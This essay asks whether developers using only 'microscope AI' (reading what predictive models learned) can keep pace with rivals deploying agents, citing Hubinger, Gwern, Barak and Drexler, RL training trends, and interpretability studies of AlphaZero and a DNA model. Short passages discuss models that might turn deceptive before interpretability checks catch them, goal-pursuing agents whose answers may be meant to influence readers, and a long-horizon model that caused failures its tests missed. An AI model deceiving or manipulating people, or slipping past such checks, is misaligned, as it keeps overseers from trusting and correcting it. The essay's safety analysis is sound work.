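# Can developers who only read knowledge out of AI models keep pace with rivals who deploy autonomous agents?

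## What would it mean to read knowledge out of AI instead of deploying agents?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting the benefits of a powerful AI model without letting the model act. A developer trains a neural network to predict some body of data, and people study the inside of the network to find out what it has learned, then use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The idea took shape in the 2010s among researchers who study how neural networks work internally, above all Chris Olah, who led a team on the subject at OpenAI. The usual alternative is an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps and takes actions without a person approving each one. Agents bring dangers that microscope AI is supposed to avoid, but they are also very useful. The people who first proposed microscope AI doubted that a laboratory or state that refused to deploy agents could keep up with rivals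 who did.

### Predictors, agents and tools

Developers design a training process that adjusts a neural network's many internal numbers until the network does well on the training data. They don't write the rules the network follows, and they can train it without understanding how it works. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a favourite saying of Olah's, that such systems are grown more than they are built. Interpretability is the study of what a network represents and computes internally.

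A predictor is a model that has learned only to predict data and takes no actions in the world. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a simple example. Given the start of a text, it estimates which word comes next. Doing that well takes a fair amount of knowledge about grammar and the text's subject, and this knowledge ends up somewhere in the network's numbers.

Definitions of an agent vary more. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* counts a system as an AI agent if it can perceive its surroundings and act on them more or less independently, using tools when a goal requires them and adapting when conditions change. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a more practical test for the commercial products it catalogues. A product counted as an agent only if it could work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps,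 change things in its environment, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. In practice, that meant it had write access to a computer and could make at least three calls to software tools on its own. According to the index, chatbots often do harm through their users, as when somebody runs malicious code that a chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

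Tool AI is the older name for systems whose outputs inform or assist people, who then decide and act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pressed the distinction in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The software plans routes far better than he could, yet it has no goal that it seeks to maximize. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. (The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that such tools lose out to agents, which are by definition better at acting.)

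### Looking inside the model

People use a tool AI for its output, but with microscope AI they mostly ignore the output and study what the model has learned. Olah explains the difference with Google Translate, which is a tool. To translate sentences, the program must have learned a great deal about how two languages correspond, but users see only one translation at a time. The microscope version would be an interface that opened up all the linguistic knowledge inside the program, so that a linguist could browse it and learn something about the languages themselves.

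The microscope comparison comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger posted in November 2019 and which is still the main statement of Olah's position. Hubinger warned at the top that everything in it was an interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believes. In the comments, Olah called the post a "pretty accurate description", credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI", and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea. Olah had written in an earlier essay that visualizing a neural network is a bit like looking through a telescope, in that one learns something about the telescope but the remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars.

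The following year Hubinger turned the idea into a procedure. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives it two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data you want to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization of its own.
2. Use the same kind of tools to work out what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

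The word "human" makes the second step stricter than the 2019 post, which allowed insights to reach the world either through a person or "in some automated way". An automated pipeline from a network's knowledge to action would be hard to distinguish from an agent. Requiring people in the pipeline keeps the proposal distinct from deploying agents, but it also limits the pipeline to the speed at which people can read.

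Researchers have since used the term more loosely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes microscope AI as training a network to model a data set, then using interpretability techniques to learn what it discovered. This description doesn't require checking the network for optimization. One of the paper's examples is a study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which is far from a pure predictor because it learned by playing to win against itself. Such studies are good evidence on whether people can learn from a model's internals, but much weaker evidence on whether they could do so if the model also had to pass that safety check.

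### Modelling and optimizing

The safety condition is appealing because a predictor that developers only inspect does not act and, if all goes well, does not choose its outputs for their effects on anyone. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, emphasized the second point in the discussion of Hubinger's post. A system that never models the downstream consequences of its outputs cannot set out to manipulate or deceive the people who read them. A question-answering system may or may not have this property, but no agent can, since even a robot vacuuming a floor has to model what its motor commands will do.

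Commenters on the post disagreed about whether training a predictor reliably produces a system like that. Gurkenglas argued that a question-answering system needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope inevitably develops understanding. Ofer replied that a predictor is also trained to give a "useful answer", namely the next word. On this view, a microscope differs only in how people use the model after training, so the training needs to be safe already. Byrnes, who was hopeful overall, also called it an open question whether a safe training procedure exists.

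The check in Hubinger's first step depends on telling modelling apart from optimizing, which here means searching through options for the one that scores best. A network trained to solve mazes might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left, or it might learn to survey the whole maze and search for the best path, and the two can look the same from outside. A world model good enough to be worth reading will probably contain some search. Hubinger argues that any model able to answer "what is the best action for agent A to take in state x" is likely running an optimization algorithm somewhere to get the answer. Decision-makers would most like to ask questions of this kind, but a pure world model would have to rule them out, answer them without optimizing, or make them safe in some other way.

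Another practical difficulty is that the tools have to catch optimization before the model becomes deceptive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic about AI in general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven and more agent-like as developers train them to be more effective, even if the engineers don't want this. That argument applies most strongly to models trained to complete tasks. It is less clear how far it applies to models trained only to predict.

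### Two kinds of competitiveness

Safety alone does not make a plan worth following. Hubinger's limiting case is doing nothing, which neither causes a catastrophe nor prevents one. Hubinger therefore grades each proposal on two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could build the system as proposed without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

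Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes what a system costs from when it is ready. If the first project to pass some threshold takes everything, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. A predictor could be cheap to train and still arrive too late, because its knowledge is no use until somebody has extracted it.

A related term, the alignment tax, refers to what a developer gives up in money, time or capability by choosing a safer way to build or use AI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment, and suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to recover it. For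 example, if a safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This measure suits microscope AI poorly. No amount of computing makes up for waiting on a human reader when a task needs a reaction within a second, though the wait may matter very little for a decision that a board will debate for a month.

Hubinger thought the success of GPT-2 made it likely that developers could build powerful predictors competitively, though it remained to be seen how competitive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. Performance was "perhaps the biggest question mark", because microscope AI gives up agents. Hubinger did not expect it to help with fine motor control, or with small decisions so numerous that hiring a person to make them would be too expensive. It had a good chance of being competitive if people mainly wanted AI for a few high-quality decisions,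 such as in automating chief executives or doing AI research. In an interview that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger called performance the "real sticky point" and gave factory management as an example of a job where the human would be too slow. These were informed guesses, made without measurements of the performance gap.

Olah was, if anything, less hopeful. According to Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release. He still had some hope of persuading the machine learning community to turn away from agents. Even if the community didn't change, the post suggests that it might be possible to stick with microscopes "for quite some time", given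 really good interpretability tools and a strong lead for the largest AI coalition over the next largest. That might be long enough to learn how to align agents or to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such a lead is best measured in months of the rival's progress, and relying on microscope AI would use up some of those months.

### Three ways of not deploying agents

People who talk about holding AI back often conflate policies with very different consequences. A developer that releases nothing gives up revenue, but its staff can still use agents to write code and run experiments all night, so it keeps the faster research. A developer that releases only tools, such as a translator or a chatbot that answers questions but takes no other actions, could also still use agents internally.

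Microscope AI requires developers to use powerful models only as sources of knowledge, internally as well as externally. A restrained developer, meaning a laboratory or state that follows this rule, has no coding agents on its engineers' machines and no agents helping to train the next model. It therefore loses research speed as well as sales. Read strictly, the rule even excludes asking the model a question and relying on the reply, since a reply is an output and the value of a microscope is supposed to come from looking inside the model. A company that keeps its strongest model off the market may still use it as an agent every day, so it has not shown that a developer can follow the rule and stay competitive. Outsiders would have trouble finding out about such use. Staufer and colleagues, for instance, left company-internal products out of their index.

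As of December 2026, the leading developers are not close to this kind of restraint. Of the 30 agents in that index, 24 were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey that the index cites, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that growth continued this year, when the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Agents now write much of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. Hubinger thought in 2020 that well-informed people might manage without agents in some jobs, including AI research, but a laboratory that wanted to test this today would first have to take agents away from its own engineers.

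## Why are agents expected to win, and where might knowledge be enough?

The best-known case against tool AI is Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which makes two arguments. The economic argument is that people pay for results and only tolerate advice. The intelligence argument is that a system learns better when it chooses its own data, experiments and computation than when it is fed a fixed data set. If only the economic argument is right, a restrained developer loses speed and sales but can still train models as knowledgeable as anyone's. If the intelligence argument is also right, its models also know less, so the developer has less knowledge to read out of them.

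### Results and advice

The economic argument is that a product that does a whole job should displace one that explains how to do it, because customers want the result. Someone who opens a map program wants to be at the destination, and someone who asks for a stock tip wants money. Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse, but allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption.

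YouTube is a commercial example. The site used to recommend videos by predicting what a person would watch next. Its engineers switched to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by letting it try things and rewarding what works. According to the essay, the work's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state" instead of showing them familiar material. The gain came from modelling how recommendations affect people, which microscope AI is supposed to avoid.

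Gwern also doubts that human judgement will stay valuable as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided the games. Chess is an unusually hard test for human judgement, though, because the rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result, whereas a company's board that decides to enter a new market may never find out whether it was right.

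### Choosing what to learn from

The argument that agents will be more intelligent is less obvious. Gwern treats many steps in machine learning as actions: choosing which part of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the network, and which real-world experiment to run. At each step, a system that makes choices tends to beat one that follows a fixed procedure.

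Active learning, in which a model chooses the data it learns from, shows how large the gain can be in theory. Suppose a model has to find the point on a line where examples switch from one class to another. If it receives labelled examples at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring its error rate down to ε. If it can choose which points are labelled, it can keep picking the middle of the uncertain stretch, halving it each time, and needs only on the order of log(1/ε) labels. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of a thousand. Real problems are rarely this simple, and for ordinary experiments the essay puts the possible gain from adaptive designs at 50% or more over naive ones.

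Acting can also produce data that nobody has. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in those games. Similarly, a data set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a model that only studied that data could not learn to grip.

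A restrained developer gives up less than the essay's long list suggests. Large language models already give more weight to some parts of a text than others, and they are still predictors. Engineers can have a simple program pick the most informative examples from a fixed pool without building anything that acts in the world. Self-play is harder to classify. It happens inside a simulator and harms nobody, but it trains a network to look for winning moves, and a network that optimizes would fail Hubinger's safety check. The restrained developer does clearly give up a machine that designs the next experiment, runs it and learns from the result.

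### Can an agent always decline to act?

Gwern adds what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do anything that a tool can do, because it can always take no action and just answer the question. Write T for the set of behaviours open to a tool, A for the set open to an agent, and V for the value of a behaviour. Since T is contained in A,

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever their training produces. The essay's two conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn where acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as hardware improves and data sets grow.

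The data condition holds better in some domains than in others. Laboratories now try to meet it by training models on millions of tasks in thousands of practice environments. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that this works best when a task is "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it at once in a simulator that resets perfectly. A thousand agents can each add the same missing feature to their own copy of a program, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout page because Amazon would detect and block them. He thinks this is one reason general computer use has progressed more slowly than coding, even though tasks in both are easy to check.

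The proof also assumes that acting has no drawback or danger that the agent overlooks. An agent declines a harmful action only if it recognizes the harm and its training has taught it to hold back. A model trained for long-running tasks can solve hard problems, but because it keeps going, it also has more chances to do something that nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after the company's staff began using such a model, the company saw failures that its tests had not captured and paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the training, and giving users more visibility and control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published soon afterwards, warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

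These costs count against agents, but they may not change who wins. OpenAI lost some time and then went back to using the model. Much of the harm from a reckless agent would fall on outsiders, and their losses don't reduce the developer's own results.

It is also a mistake to treat an agent that only answers questions as a kind of tool. Its developer trained it to pursue goals, so anyone who reads its answers has to wonder what they are meant to achieve. A developer who only reads knowledge out of models gives up the advantages of agents to be sure that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reader, and an agent can't provide that assurance just by limiting itself to answers.

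An older forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If you ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, the best plan will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, because a clever AI is one of the most effective resources its owner has. A commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't direct people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. A defender of the post replied that telling the tool only to suggest a plan is no protection, since the plan itself may be to build an agent. The argument has less force against microscope AI, where nobody asks the model for plans, but its users could still decide on their own that building an agent is the best plan. Hubinger even counts it as an advantage of microscope AI that it might teach people how to build other systems safely.

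### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who now works at OpenAI, disputes the intelligence argument but not the economic one, and accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that a system can be intelligent without being an agent. On this view, a model's intelligence grows with its size and the computation and data used to train it, and predicting static data is the best way to use a great deal of computation. Developers could not run trillions of training steps if the model had to take an action and wait for a reward at each one. Most of the model's intelligence therefore comes from training the predictor, and the later training that turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader adds only a light adapter. Barak put the predictor's share of the computation at 99.9% for models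 like GPT-3.5.

Gwern's essay takes a somewhat similar view, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

If Barak is right, a restrained developer can have an underlying model as good as anyone's. But a rival can have the same model and add the adapter that turns it into an agent, using a thousandth of the computation. A smaller adapter would make it easier for developers to abandon restraint.

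### How developers train frontier models now

The 99.9% figure is out of date. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of scaling up next-word prediction to 2018–2023. OpenAI increased this training, called pretraining, a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Growth then slowed, and developers turned to training existing predictors further with reinforcement learning. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came only from later training.

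Suppliers and smaller developers have seen the same shift. A manager at Scale AI, which helps several large developers train their models, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). The coding software company Cursor disclosed that it had used more computation on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model (Digital Applied, 2026, *Post-Training Is the Moat*).

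These numbers measure different things, and none measures reinforcement learning's share of training in a leading general model. Measuring that share by spending can also overstate its share of computation. When Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates training costs, it assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining but only 5–20% during reinforcement learning, because the model spends so much time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar of reinforcement learning buys half as much computation as a dollar of pretraining. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI also cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that its efficiency has probably improved considerably since o1 and o3.

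It also matters which kind of training makes the models better. In November 2026, OpenAI published scores (lower is better) for how well its base models predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi notes that the scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Prediction improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge gain by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once it had upgraded to a base model with a score of about 0.76. Zvi accepts this account but questions how much of the jump the better base model caused, since everything else was improving too. Ord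 worries that the flat stretch in the scores is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

Taken at face value, the record up to late 2025 favours Gwern, while the evidence from 2026 is more favourable to Barak. Pretraining and reinforcement learning also depend on each other. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the 2023 work on reasoning as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which suggests that reinforcement learning drew on abilities the models already had. Reinforcement learning also has limits. The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that skills learned this way carry over to new situations only to some extent.

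A base model's predictive score roughly measures how much it has learned about its data. If scores hardly changed for three years, a developer who used only microscope AI would have found about as much to read in GPT-4 as in the base model underneath GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 could do far more. That developer would have kept up in knowledge over those years but fallen badly behind in usefulness. Since GPT-5.3, there should be more to read again. In 2020, Hubinger left open whether developers would need reinforcement learning to do anything powerful. They have since relied on it to make agents competent, but it is still unclear how much it adds to what a model knows.

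### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, challenges the economic argument from another side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He points out that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A collection of specialized systems, including systems that develop new services, could therefore do everything people hope to get from one general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, and could also improve AI technology itself. Developers could test the parts separately and set competing systems to check each other's work, so Drexler sees no compelling reason to build the general agent.

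A service in this sense, as defined on LessWrong, delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Many of today's products fit this definition fairly well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes Codex and Claude Code as "agent harnesses", software that breaks a large project into tasks a model can handle. The user assigns a job, and the system works on it and then stops.

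But Codex and Claude Code are agents too, since they edit files and run programs without a person approving each step. Drexler never meant to exclude such systems, and he lists self-driving cars and other task-focused agents among the services. His argument should reassure people who fear a single machine with open-ended goals, but it offers little to a developer that deploys no agents, because that developer can't provide most of those services either. Part of the argument is also out of date, because one general model can now provide many services that Drexler expected from specialized systems. He has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to develop.

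### Where knowledge might be enough

Neither reply shows that tools can match agents everywhere, so it makes sense to compare them job by job, as Hubinger did. He distinguished a few weighty decisions from motor control or masses of small choices, a distinction that depends on how much a person costs per decision. Where that cost is low, better understanding may be all that the person lacks. Human decision-makers may even command a market premium, because other people find it easier to negotiate with them.

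A separate proposal, STEM AI, would confine a model to scientific and technical problems. Hubinger thinks solving some of these, such as protein folding or nanotechnology, could bring economic benefits that easily surpass those of any other form of advanced AI. The same reasoning would apply if scientists learned something new about proteins from a microscope AI.

Dwarkesh's point about practice gives another way to sort the jobs. Agents should gain most where they can practice thousands of times in a simulator, and least where each attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to repeat. In the cases below, the two tests mostly give the same results.

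In all of these cases, a rival that deploys agents can also look inside its models, so Gwern's superset argument works rather well when applied to developers instead of machines. Developers who only read knowledge out of their models learn nothing that their rivals can't also learn. At best they keep pace, unless agents seriously harm the developers who deploy them.

Drug discovery is probably the restrained developer's strongest case. In Gwern's example of a tool AI, a model sorts chemical structures into promising and unpromising, and doctors run the trials. Trials are slow because researchers have to wait to see how patients fare, and an agent can't make a disease progress faster. Drexler adds that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight of clinical work and of experiments on living subjects. Agents could still speed up the earlier stages, for instance by running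 laboratory experiments day and night, so a rival would bring more candidates to the clinic. But if drugs fail because biologists have misunderstood the disease, more candidates of a similar kind would mostly add to the number waiting for trials. A better understanding of the disease would be worth more, and people might get it from a predictor trained on biological data.

Knowledge also seems to be enough, at first, for corporate and state strategy. Drexler argues that competition pushes people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as launching a defensive missile, because speed decides the outcome. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and there is usually time to think. American nuclear strategy provides for a response within minutes, yet officials have spent decades planning and revising it. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and leave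 the choice to people.

This argument only partly applies to microscope AI, because producing a list of excellent options requires a search for the best action, and the microscope's safety check is meant to exclude such searches. A strategist could still use microscope AI to better understand how markets, voters or rival governments behave. That could be very valuable, and it avoids a danger Drexler takes seriously, that competition will reward AI advisers for being persuasive. But the strategist would have to turn that knowledge into a plan and then find people to carry it out. A competitor with agents could try many small versions of a plan in the time the strategist's firm took to launch one.

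Developers who forgo agents lose the most ground in software. Writing a program takes thousands of choices too small to discuss with anyone, and the computer tests many of them immediately. The same features make coding easy to practise. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real problems from open-source projects, Digital Applied reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and credits later training for the difference. It also reports an April 2026 option agreement between SpaceX and Cursor that priced the coding company at $60 billion and carried a $10 billion breakup fee. That price reflects what a buyer thinks coding agents could be worth, rather than what they earn now. A programmer might learn a great deal about good design by looking inside a model, but would still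 have to write the code.

Cyber defenders face the same problem, and they also face an opponent. In its post on pacing, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety commitments for powerful models. An attacker with agents that capable could attack many companies at once and try again the next day. Defenders have to notice an intrusion, block it and repair the software quickly, which is the kind of tactical work Drexler expects people to hand to machines.

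Knowledge is more useful to defenders before an attack. Somebody who learned about a new class of software flaw from a model's internals could design systems without it, or write a filter that blocks attempts to exploit it. The filter would be an ordinary program rather than an agent, and it would run at machine speed. Learning a principle from a model and building it into conventional software may be the restrained developer's best option wherever there are too many decisions for people to make, including in some kinds of motor control. The method works for threats and situations that somebody has foreseen, but when an attacker improvises, people have to write the next version by hand.

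### AI research as the deciding case

AI research matters more than the other cases because it determines how good everyone's next model will be. A developer that falls behind in it will eventually have worse predictors to read knowledge out of, so it will also know less about drugs and strategy. Falling behind in software is less serious because a developer can buy software.

Hubinger grouped AI research with the work of chief executives as "high-level, big-picture decision-making". That fairly describes one part of the job, deciding which ideas deserve a large training run, but a laboratory makes few such decisions a year. Each one involves many smaller tasks: writing the code, choosing the settings, watching the run, finding out why it failed and trying again. Gwern repeats a joke among researchers that they tune networks by "grad student descent", and argues that learning systems should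 take over the tuning, then the design of the networks, and eventually most of the process.

When people coded and ran every experiment, that work limited how often they had to decide what to try next. A researcher who waited a week for a colleague to code an experiment had a week to think about the next one. Agents that write and run experiments can return hundreds of results overnight, and each result calls for another decision. A laboratory can let the agents make most of those decisions, or it can have people make them and leave the agents idle for much of the day. A developer that only reads knowledge out of models has neither option, because its people have to carry out the experiments as well as choose them.

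Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow AI research down, but his argument favors developers who deploy agents. He distinguishes people who participate, doing some of the work inside the research loop and possibly delaying it, from people who guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results from outside, and people who monitor it for danger and step in when necessary. Guidance and monitoring need not delay the research, but the loop can run without people only because AI systems do the work inside it. Microscope AI requires people to participate at every turn, since nothing learned from the model has any effect until a person has understood it and acted on it.

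Two things could narrow the gap. The first is a shortage of computing power. Large experiments need expensive chips, and if a laboratory has more ideas than it can test, extra agents will mostly add to the queue for chips. Choosing the right experiment would then matter more than running many of them, and reading knowledge out of models might well provide the insight into how networks learn that helps developers choose. This helps less with small experiments and programming, which use few chips and a lot of labour.

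The second is the rivals' own caution. Zvi quotes Barak as saying that at OpenAI, clever ideas make models better, better models are better at having clever ideas, and it would be unwise to run this loop faster than people can monitor and control the results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki concluded that confidence in monitoring, more than capability, will increasingly set the pace of progress. If that happens, laboratories with agents will also spend time waiting for people, but only to check work the agents have already done, while the restrained developer will still need people to do the work itself.

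Hubinger's classification still applies to choosing a research direction, but no longer to most of the work that follows. A developer that only reads knowledge out of models, and has good tools for doing so, might choose its experiments as well as anyone, or better. But it would run far fewer of them, which would delay the predictive models it hoped to learn from.

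## What have people learned so far by looking inside models?

A developer that runs fewer experiments than its rivals has to learn more from each model it trains. There is little evidence of how much people can learn this way. The two best examples are a study in which chess grandmasters learned ideas extracted from a program that plays better than they do, and one that used a model of human DNA to find a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Most other work has found things specialists already knew.

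### Teaching grandmasters from inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess without human games and became far stronger than any person, so it is a good place to look for knowledge that people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's network for new chess concepts and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. A later version appeared in PNAS in April 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

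AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that a position has more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. If z is the list for a position and v is the direction, the amount of the concept is v · z, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

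To find useful directions, they relied on the way the program looks ahead. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers recorded the network's numbers along the chosen continuation, z⁺, and along a worse one that the program had explored, z⁻. They then looked for a direction with

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, and preferred directions that use only a few of the network's numbers. This is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve reliably because it has no dead ends that look like the best answer. The solution picks out something that the good continuation has and the bad one lacks, but it comes with no name or explanation.

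Most of these directions were useless for teaching. The researchers tested each concept on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that scored high on the concept, trained the weaker version to copy the finished program's choices in some of them, and checked whether it then did better in the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and dropped any concept that the human games could account for just as well. That eliminated 27.1% of the remainder and left 17 or 18 of every thousand original concepts.

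The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles built around the surviving concepts. Next they studied more puzzles along with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they solved puzzles they had not seen before. Each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles, split equally across the three phases.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
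| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

All four players improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. Percentages make the individual gains look bigger than they are. The fourth player, for example, solved only one more puzzle. Taken alone, only the first player's gain is hard to attribute to luck. The puzzles also differed from phase to phase, so the last set may have been easier for some players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard given how strong the program is, but matching its moves on selected puzzles doesn't show that the players would win more games.

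The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Strong players who spent the same time on ordinary AlphaZero games might have improved just as much by picking up the program's style. If so, the improvement came from watching a superhuman player, and looking inside the network added nothing.

The study also departs from Hubinger's version of microscope AI, because AlphaZero would fail the safety check and the method for finding concepts depends on AlphaZero's search for winning moves. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, which are outputs, and never had to interpret the network's numbers. The internals only determined which positions they saw.

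Another chess study suggests that human concepts are scarcest in the parts of a network where they would most help people understand its play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Familiar concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which account for its superior play. Those deeper layers may well contain ideas that people could learn, as some of AlphaZero's evidently did, but people have no existing terms for them.

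### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's

The Alzheimer's study used Pleiades, a model much closer to a pure predictor. The company Prima Mente built it with seven billion parameters and trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA data. Each token represented a letter of the genetic code or a methyl group, a chemical tag that affects which genes are active. The model learned to predict the next token and later to reconstruct sequences, and it takes no actions.

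Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from blood, which contains short fragments of DNA from dying cells. The samples came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The system did well, but the researchers found it hard to tell which biological mechanisms lay behind its predictions, according to *BioByte 127*, Decoding Bio's newsletter summary of the original preprint.

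To find out, Prima Mente worked with Goodfire, a company that specializes in interpretability. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes the analysis. Its main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to name. A single number inside a model usually reflects many different things at once, so reading the numbers one by one tells people little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity x as a longer list of features z, most of them zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the original from that list. If x̂ is the reconstruction, the standard version trains the autoencoder to minimize

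‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognizable thing. Goodfire used a variant that limits the number of active features directly.

Goodfire traced the classifier's decisions back through the features and found that nine of them accounted for most of its performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate instead, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Fragment length carries biological information because DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein. A length of 167 letter pairs, for example, matches the DNA wrapped around a single spool plus the connecting stretch. Pleiades represented lengths near such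 values distinctively.

The researchers then built a much simpler test that doesn't need Pleiades. They took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamplings of the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were selected in at least 90% of them. They made the prediction with a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the 11 values and converts it into a probability.

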